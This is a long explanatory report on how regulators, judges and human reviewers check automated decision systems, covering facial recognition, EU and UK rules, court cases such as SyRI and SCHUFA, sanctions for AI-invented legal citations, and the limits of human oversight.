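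In a six-month trial in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the previous year. This is much weaker evidence than the arrests, because the Home Office does not compare Croydon with similar areas without cameras. It also does not say how many of the 173 arrests the police would have made anyway, though some of the suspects had presumably been avoiding them.

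Basu's argument works better for London than for Detroit. A human made the final decision in both places, but the Met's officers meet the person and can check a document within minutes, whereas Detroit's detective built a case on paper and sent colleagues to make an arrest.

In most of the United States, nobody knows whether the arrests gained through facial recognition outweigh the mistakes. Most police departments do not have to report that they use it, and few keep detailed records of searches, so researchers cannot work out how many searches lead to a correct arrest, how many to the wrong person and how many to nothing. The true number of wrongful arrests could be close to the known number or many times larger, because the known cases are only those in which someone discovered the search and proved the mistake, usually with a lawyer's help. A defendant who never learns about the search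 cannot challenge it, and an innocent one may plead guilty to get out of jail.

The Met's counts of faces, alerts and false alerts are useful because outsiders can draw on them to criticise its use of the cameras. They take little effort to collect, since the system generates most of them automatically.

### The EU's limits

The EU AI Act regulates both decisions. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. Even for these uses, a country must pass a law allowing them. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. London's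 practice would not meet these conditions, because police there look for thousands of people at once, including suspected thieves, on the authority of a police officer.

The Act is looser about retrospective searches. Police will generally need approval within 48 hours to search for a suspect, but not when they are first trying to identify one from facts directly linked to the crime, as Detroit's detective was. They may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on the output. As a rule, two trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country can waive this for its police if it considers it disproportionate. These duties are part of the high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027.

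Much therefore depends on whether a search is live or retrospective. The Act counts a search as live if the police capture, compare and identify faces "without a significant delay", but it does not say how long that is. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the police ban events such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, a petty offence that is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Officers would probably break the EU ban if they identified marchers during the march, but the ban would not apply if they searched the recordings a few days later. Tens of thousands of people marched that June despite a police ban, and the police then announced that they would not penalise participants.

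## How judges decide what AI rules require

Any of these officials' decisions can end up before a judge. A judge usually has more time for a case than an inspector does and hears from both sides. But few judges have studied computing, and they depend mostly on the evidence others bring them.

Judges can often decide a case about AI without examining the technology. The High Court upheld London's facial-recognition policy without deciding how well the cameras work, and the court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine because the Italian authority was not entitled to decide the case. Judges find it harder to avoid examining the technology when the person suing wants to know what a system did with their data.

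### What a judge has to go on

The parties supply most of the evidence, such as technical documents, logs and statements from the people who built or used the system. The judge can usually order a party to hand over material it has withheld. Judges can also hear experts. In England and the United States, each side normally hires its own, so a judge with no technical background may have to choose between two specialists who disagree. Courts in Austria and Germany more often appoint an expert themselves.

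When the evidence leaves a point unclear, the burden of proof determines who loses. Suppose a rejected job applicant says that software alone turned her down, the employer says that a recruiter read her application, and neither has a record of what happened. The judge will rule against whichever side has to prove its account, and doesn't need to know anything about the software to do so.

The burden of proof matters a lot in AI disputes because the company or agency usually holds nearly all the evidence. Two European rules help the person suing. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires a government to justify any interference with private life.

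### A fraud model the judges never saw

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on a system whose workings the Dutch government would not reveal. SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records from bodies such as the tax office, benefit agencies and municipalities to find people who might be committing fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including work, housing and property. If SyRI flagged someone, investigators could receive a "risk report" on that person, which the ministry could keep for up to two years. Civil-rights groups, a trade-union federation and two writers sued.

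The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the government described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies. The government said the model gave points for each risk indicator, more for the less probable ones, and ignored cases that scored below a fixed cut-off. But it refused to disclose the indicators, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid them.

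A flagged person would need those details. Suppose an unusual indicator is worth six points, a common one two, and the cut-off is seven. Someone with both indicators scores eight. If the common indicator came from an outdated address, correcting the address would lower the score to six and clear them, but without those details they would not know that it mattered.

The judges wrote that they could not assess whether the government's description of SyRI was correct. They assumed in the government's favour that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it, and then examined the law's safeguards. They also accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

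The government lost because outsiders could not check SyRI. The law did not set out which facts could indicate fraud or how the model combined them, and officials had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased connections, for instance to low income or an immigrant background. Analysts looked for false positives before issuing a report, but the judges considered this not enough because the final selection was also secret. They held that the legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding effect.

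Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who had filed a brief criticising SyRI, called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). But the ruling was narrow. The judges could not determine whether SyRI was biased or even accurate, so they asked whether anyone outside the government could verify that it was fair. A government might therefore do better in court by publishing a poor model in full than by hiding a good one.

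They also left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, although they found that it significantly affected the person's private life.

### When a score counts as the decision

A similar question reached the EU's highest court from Germany. The credit agency SCHUFA gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

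The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, saying nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking German law. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the protection. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

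In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by applying the three conditions of Article 22 to the score itself:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculation of someone's ability to pay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automated.
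3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The score therefore counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally grants or refuses the loan. A judge can apply this test without knowing the formula, but has to find out what lenders do with the scores. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applications with low scores, the score plainly played a determining role. If it refuses only 600, it must also be considering other things, and the judgment is little help because it sets no percentage.

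SCHUFA had also argued that a court could check only whether the authority had handled the complaint properly. The Court of Justice instead allowed a full review, so judges can replace a data-protection official's reading of the law with their own. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

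### What explanation a person is owed

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain its reasoning. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had not done so. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

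CK then asked Vienna's city council, which enforces such rulings, to make the agency comply. The council refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again.

The administrative court in Vienna believed that only an expert could determine what the agency had to disclose, so it appointed one. The items the expert listed for disclosure included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the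 refusal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

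The Vienna court had asked its expert the wrong question. An engineer checking a calculation reasonably asks for the formula, but what makes an explanation meaningful to a customer is a legal question that a judge should answer.

The agency had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests to decide how much the person may see.

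This makes the judge's job more technical than it was in The Hague, where the judges never saw the model and held the secrecy against the government. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a judge may receive a formula in confidence and have to work out whether the company's simple explanation matches it, while the person with the most interest in finding a mistake cannot see the formula. An expert would be well placed to make that comparison.

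The procedure is also slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the federal court had decided in CK's favour.

### Drivers for Uber and Ola

Judges in Amsterdam had reached similar conclusions before either judgment. In April 2023 the city's Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It said employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was more than symbolic. They treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions, which Uber had to explain.

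The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud-probability scores, and rejected trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to withhold the explanation. Like the job applicant example, the Uber case depended on what people had done, and Uber had to prove it.

In all three disputes, an official or a lower court sided with the company at some stage. Edelman found similar deference among American judges who accepted employers' complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment. The higher courts in these disputes were more sceptical, but most people do not appeal when an authority refuses them, so officials' deference usually stands.

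Some authorities now enforce the duty to explain without waiting for a court. Hamburg's authority, for example, fined the finance company for poorly explaining why it had refused credit-card applications.

### Cases that do not exist

Many more judges have encountered AI through legal filings that cite invented cases. A chatbot can make up a plausible case name, reference and quotation, an error known as a hallucination. Judges mostly respond by applying the long-standing duty of whoever signs a filing to check what it says. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

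Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

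The fall may be real, but two quarterly declines are weak evidence, and judges may also have stopped writing about an error they now see often. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which citation errors did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models. But GPT-5.1 was one of the models that did badly, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It omits filings that nobody caught, so it does not measure how often AI invents citations. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in mid-October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A separate list for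 the United Kingdom, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

Most American lawyers in the database did not have to pay anything, as far as its entries show. Vaquill found a payment of more than a dollar in 158 of the 587 cases (27 percent) and a professional sanction in 116 (20 percent). The median payment was $3,000, though some payments covered the opponent's legal fees. The better-known cases vary widely:

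| Case | What the lawyers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Filed invented cases and made misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | Noticed the problem, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days had to be served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–2026 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them | $110,204 |
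| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Did not accept responsibility or answer the court openly | $2,500 |
| *United States v. Farris*, 2026 | Cited real cases with invented quotations | No fee for the work, and a disciplinary referral |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Corrected the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before that court |

A few weeks before *Farris*, the same appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each in another case, Vaquill also reports. In one of the more lenient decisions, a New York court found troubling ethical lapses but saw no need for a disciplinary investigation, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

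### Why the penalties differ

Judges appear to respond both to the error and to what the lawyer does next. Feldman (2026) found that nearly every incident with a highly material error had serious consequences. Such consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted the blame or repeated the misconduct, and much rarer when they promptly admitted the mistake.

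The judges' own reasons support this. In *Fletcher*, they wrote that the lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* notes that in *Couvrette* the other side had repeatedly pointed out the suspect citations. The judge called the partial deletion a cover-up. Still, Feldman's result is a correlation, and lawyers who confess at once may also have made smaller mistakes.

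Judges also tend to treat people without lawyers more gently. An Oklahoma school employee who was suing his employer cited fictitious cases in a motion. The school district asked for $7,000, but the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Leniency makes sense because, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out, people without lawyers cannot use commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI invents cases. But their opponents still have to spend time and money looking for cases that don't exist.

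Courts and commentators disagree about how much a judge should consider the lawyer's state of mind. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), a retired judge and a law professor, want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, they question harsh sanctions because fake citations typically do little substantive harm. In December 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals set a fixed charge for each infraction and ordered a Portland lawyer to pay $2,000, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). A fixed charge is easy to predict and apply, but used alone it would penalize a lawyer who confesses immediately as much as one who lies, removing the incentive for honesty that other courts have created.

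All these judges could find the problem with the filings by searching a database to check whether the cited cases existed, so differences in technical knowledge probably explain little of the variation in penalties.

### Do judges need technical training?

Few people who work in courts have had any AI training. In a survey that UNESCO published in 2024, 44 percent of respondents had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. The 563 respondents, from 96 countries, included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges. The newer figures cover only use. ComplexDiscovery cites a 2026 Northwestern University study in which more than 60 percent of US federal judges said they used AI tools in their judicial work.

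Some judges have made the same mistake as the lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee called out two judges for publishing faulty rulings. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinations.

There is a strong case that judges need only good procedure, not technical training, to rule on someone else's AI system, which is a different skill from using a chatbot safely. Judges already decide medical cases without being doctors. The most important European rulings on automated decisions depended on who had to prove what, how banks used a score and what Uber's employees had done, all questions a judge could answer without examining the software. Technical training also goes out of date quickly, unlike knowledge of the burden of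 proof.

But procedure has limits. It did not enable the judges in The Hague to determine whether SyRI was biased. It also favours people who can afford to use it, such as the coalition that sued over SyRI, because experts are expensive and cases can take years. A judge also needs some technical knowledge to use an expert well, as the Vienna court's question showed. Some knowledge of statistics might have helped the High Court assess how longer watchlists affect passers-by in Thompson and Carlo's case.

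These mistakes suggest that every judge should take a short course on error rates, thresholds and what to ask an expert, rather than on programming. The case for anything longer is weak because neither survey measured whether training improves judges' decisions. Judges could appoint independent experts at public expense, which would probably help more than training, especially when a company shows its formula only to the court.

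## Rules that rely on an official to check the machine

Few people challenge an automated decision in court. Many AI rules are meant to protect people earlier, by requiring someone to check the software's output before it affects anyone. This person may be a caseworker, a recruiter or a judge passing sentence. Legislators assume that the checker will notice a bad result and overrule it.

Ben Green (2022), then at the University of Michigan, examined that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for a human check on government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what these rules require. Most of the evidence supports him, but the exceptions help to explain when a human check is worth having.

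### How the law requires a check

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An organisation can avoid such a restriction by adding a human reviewer. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths and LOTI, London's local-government innovation office, notes that in Britain human review both helps determine whether a decision legally counts as solely automated and is itself a compliance task under data-protection law.

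Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to claim more human review than they carry out. European guidelines say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and since the SCHUFA judgment a score can count as the decision. An official still has to find out what the reviewer did.

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a separate duty for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output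 without enough checking.

An inspector would have trouble enforcing that last requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that proving someone relied too much on a system requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair decision is, and the provider and the employer may define fairness differently. For now, they think expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. They also point out that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility. A provider can add an override button, for instance, but the employer decides how many cases each recruiter handles.

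American courts have relied on warning judges about the limits of risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Indiana's highest court had reached a similar conclusion about risk scores in 2010.

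### What the checker must have

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a significant decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement. Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided they inform the person and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act's rules on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

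The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister can settle particular cases by regulation. The test for the intelligence services is much easier to meet. The restriction does not apply to their decisions if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, apparently even if nobody uses it.

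Regulators have tried to explain the word in guidance. The British regulator's draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is the most specific about what counts. Its Dutch counterpart published a longer discussion, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), as a consultation draft in March 2025 and final guidance that July. Between them, they expect a reviewer to have:

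- authority to change the result, in practice as well as on paper;
- the information behind the result, and access to relevant facts that the software did not consider;
- enough time for the kind of decision involved;
- the competence to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.

The ICO says the reviewer should apply its criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the remaining decisions get no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. People who designed the software or typed in the data do not count as reviewers.

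The ICO gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness. This check is easy because the manager can compare the records with other facts and may know, for example, that the employee was at the dentist. A recruiter who receives a prediction that an applicant will perform badly has no comparable fact to check it against.

Poland's job centres show how a reviewer can have formal authority but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear instructions on when to intervene. Some managers discouraged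 or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The staff handbook also warned advisers that the system recorded every change.

British employers have similar problems. The ICO spoke to about 30 employers about their recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that some employers described their tools as decision support although nobody was meaningfully involved in the decisions. These employers may have believed what they said, since a recruiter who presses the final button can easily feel responsible for a decision that the software's ranking has already determined.

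The EDPS adds that reviewers must want to protect the people concerned, a condition the British and Dutch lists only touch on. Their employer can weaken this motivation. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but management set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees sent notices out without a proper check.

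### Green's case against human oversight

Green doubts that better conditions would solve the problem. Agencies usually buy predictive software because they believe it predicts better than their staff. They then ask those staff to recognise when it is wrong, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this contradiction and called the monitor's job "an impossible task" in a 1983 paper on industrial automation.

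Some people who check software show automation bias, which means they follow its bad advice or overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Other people reject good advice. In the experiments Green reviews, software often improved people's predictions overall, but when people departed from its advice, they were typically wrong to do so.

He argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it makes a poor tool look acceptable. Legislators approve an algorithm they would not trust to decide alone once a person has the final say, even though that person cannot correct its faults. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the person. Detroit's police chief, for instance, blamed sloppy detective work for the arrest of Robert Williams. Austria's employment service has praised its algorithm as precise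 and objective, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

Green considers *Loomis* the clearest example. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use the score because it could improve sentencing, then upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not affected it. He writes that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

This criticism is partly right. The court's reason for upholding the sentence is hard to reconcile with its reason for allowing the tool. But its general rule, that a score may inform a sentence without determining it, is not contradictory. A judge who is undecided between probation and a short prison term after weighing everything else could choose probation because of a low score. Green's practical objection is stronger. Judges who receive a score tend to give more weight to risk without noticing, so a warning not to rely too much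 on the score may not help. Judges also learn from the warning that the tool may be biased, but not whether it is wrong about the defendant in front of them.

His claim that human oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without it. He does show that agencies cite human oversight to answer critics. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse, said its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

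Green does not want to leave decisions to software alone. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

### Judges and child-welfare screeners

The American studies of the late 2010s that Green cites examined professionals using real scores at work, rather than volunteers in a laboratory. In Kentucky, judges received a risk score for each defendant when deciding whom to release before trial. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Her study and others, covering several American jurisdictions, found that judges often overrode recommendations to release a defendant, and so kept more people in jail than the tools advised.

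Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge sees but the score does not reflect, so the unequal result does not prove that any particular override was biased. But a policy that relies on overrides to remove bias must account for judges using them unequally.

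The judges departed from the score too readily for automation bias to explain these results. A warning like the one in *Loomis* might even make things worse by giving judges another reason to do what they would have done anyway.

The Allegheny County study had a better result. When a report of possible neglect or abuse comes in, a screener sees a score that predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years, and helps decide whether to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when the tool produced faulty scores, screeners overrode many of them.

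The screeners' task probably helped. They had the report, which described a particular child and worry, so they could see when a score did not fit it. Their supervisors also had full discretion over which reports to investigate. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch a score that is wrong in a particular case. It does not show that they could tell if the tool scored every poor family slightly too high, because each score might look plausible.

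Medical studies suggest that expertise alone is not enough to catch a machine's errors. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased assistant

The largest recent test of human oversight comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some worked without AI, while others received recommendations from either a generic system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The researchers also held interviews and workshops to find out how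 participants had reached their decisions.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias.

Individual reviewers could hardly have done much better. Discrimination by software usually appears in a pattern of recommendations, not in a single one. If a system recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 equally qualified women, a recruiter who sees one rejected woman cannot tell whether she is among the 15 more women who would have been recommended at the men's rate. Someone with all 200 results could find the gap in minutes.

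According to the EDPS, participants in the interviews and workshops also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when they had only inferred those interests. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Participants in this experiment did not face the consequences of a bad hire or a bad loan, so a real recruiter might examine a recommendation more carefully. But a real recruiter also has a manager, a deadline and many more applications, and these seem more likely to weaken the check than strengthen it.

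### A flag without a reason

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how little a reviewer can do without information. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The authority scored benefit applications for risk using software separate from the SyRI system that judges in The Hague struck down. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why the software had flagged a case.

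Suppose software marks a family's file "high risk" because the address field is empty. If the caseworker knows the reason, she can find out within a minute that the mother has a protected address because of a violent former partner. If she does not, she has to search the whole file for something suspicious. Almost any family's paperwork contains a missing receipt or an inconsistent date, so a check meant to catch the software's mistakes can end up producing evidence that seems to support them.

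Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people tend to hold on to the first thing they see, an effect known as anchoring, so a reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" will judge everything else with that label in mind. It suggests replacing a general risk score with a description of the particular risk. It also suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the software did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume that every file has something wrong with it.

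Explanations can mislead too. In a 2021 experiment, also described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression with the help of software. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A plausible explanation of why the software is right makes people more confident in it. An explanation such as "The address field is empty" is more useful because the caseworker can check it.

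Better reasons would not have prevented the whole scandal, because officials also applied harsh repayment rules. A reviewer who correctly finds a small error can still do serious damage if the law treats the error as grounds for reclaiming a year's benefits.

### Seven minutes a case

Time is the easiest of the four requirements for an outsider to check. Suppose a benefits office's software flags 200 cases a day, and four people review 50 each. If each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews after breaks, meetings and email, they can spend an average of 7.2 minutes on each case.

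In seven minutes an experienced reviewer could open the file, read the reason for the flag, compare it with one or two records and write a short note. That may be enough to catch a misplaced comma in an income figure, but it does not leave time to telephone the person, wait for a payslip or read a medical report.

Difficult cases can also take much longer than the average. Suppose five of the 50 need 40 minutes each because the reviewer has to contact somebody. Those five take 200 minutes, which leaves about three and a half minutes for each of the other 45. A reviewer under pressure will be tempted to spend less time on the difficult cases, where a person could add the most.

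| Situation | Cases per reviewer | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers, one check per case | 50 | 7.2 |
| One reviewer is ill | about 67 | 5.4 |
| Two people check every case independently | 100 | 3.6 |
| Twelve reviewers, one check per case | about 17 | 21.6 |

Having more than one person independently check a decision is a popular safeguard, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends it for decisions with serious effects. Without more staff, however, a second check halves the time for each one, as the third row shows, and two hurried reviewers who see the same label may make the same mistake. The checklist also recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during reviews. These limits would protect reviewers' time if managers enforced them.

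Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is "no ideal time unit" for reviewing a decision, because some decisions need more thought than others. This is true, but it leaves an inspector without a number to enforce. The inspector could ask the office what a proper review of a typical case involves, time a few, and compare the result with the time the daily workload allows. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the rota allows seven, the reviewers cannot be doing the review the office described. The office would need nearly three times as many reviewers, or it could flag fewer cases.

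### When overrides improve decisions

A reviewer who catches mistakes will also overturn some correct results. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office catch half of the wrong flags but also dismiss one in ten of the correct ones. They then reduce the total number of errors only if a large enough share of the software's flags are wrong.

| Wrong flags among the 200 | Errors without review | Errors after review |
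|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 40 missed + 12 new = 52 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 missed + 16 new = 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 missed + 19 new = 24 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in each row. They help a lot when the software is poor and slightly when it is fairly good, but they do harm when it is very good. At these rates, they break even at about 33 wrong flags in 200. This is one reason Green's "impossible task" becomes harder as software improves, and why a check that worked with an old system may need retesting after an upgrade.

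Errors often shouldn't be counted equally, though, because wrongly accusing a family of fraud may be much worse than missing an overpayment. If the office considers it five times as bad, the ten wrong flags in the last row count as 50 without review. With review, the five remaining accusations count as 25 and the 19 missed overpayments as 19, for a total of 44. With that weighting, review is worth having even when the software is very accurate. An agency has to decide how bad each error is before it can judge whether its reviewers are doing a good job.

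The share of results that reviewers override is hard to interpret by itself, because a low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking it. Some guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree occasionally just to show that they are reviewing the results. The EDPS, by contrast, warns that a system that needs frequent correction is not ready for use, and that the agency should fix it before relying on staff to compensate.

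Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks, as the screeners in Allegheny County probably did, and can check it in the time available. Making a preliminary judgement before seeing the software's answer also seems to help. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, considers this one promising. Managers also must not punish reviewers for disagreeing with the software, as the Polish advisers feared they would.

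None of this helps much with discrimination that only shows across many cases. To find it, the agency has to test the software or have someone compare results for whole groups.

An agency can directly test how well its reviewers catch mistakes in individual cases. The EDPS suggests planting simulated errors among the cases, where this would not affect real people, and recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. The agency should also plant some correct results and count how many the reviewers overturn.

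## What makes officials' decisions more consistent

An agency that tests its reviewers with planted cases will probably find that they disagree with one another and with the software. Inspectors and judges also disagree, even about identical facts. Agencies have tried to reduce such disagreement with checklists, training, joint inspections, specialist advice and audits. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from fields such as food safety and medicine, so it applies only indirectly to AI.

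### Uniform decisions or good judgement

Two employers that use the same hiring software in the same way should get the same answer from an inspector. Otherwise the law treats them unequally, and neither can plan. Elias (2017), who managed restaurant inspections in King County (which includes Seattle), argued in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* that consistent inspections are also fairer to staff, produce reliable data and leave businesses less room to game the system.

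The classic argument against strict uniformity is *Going by the Book* (1982), by the American scholars Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. They argued that businesses differ more than any rule-writer can foresee, so an inspector who enforces every rule literally will often demand expensive changes that protect nobody. Companies then grow resentful, share less information and do only what the rules require. In their view, a good inspector may overlook a trivial violation and use the goodwill to get a serious danger fixed.

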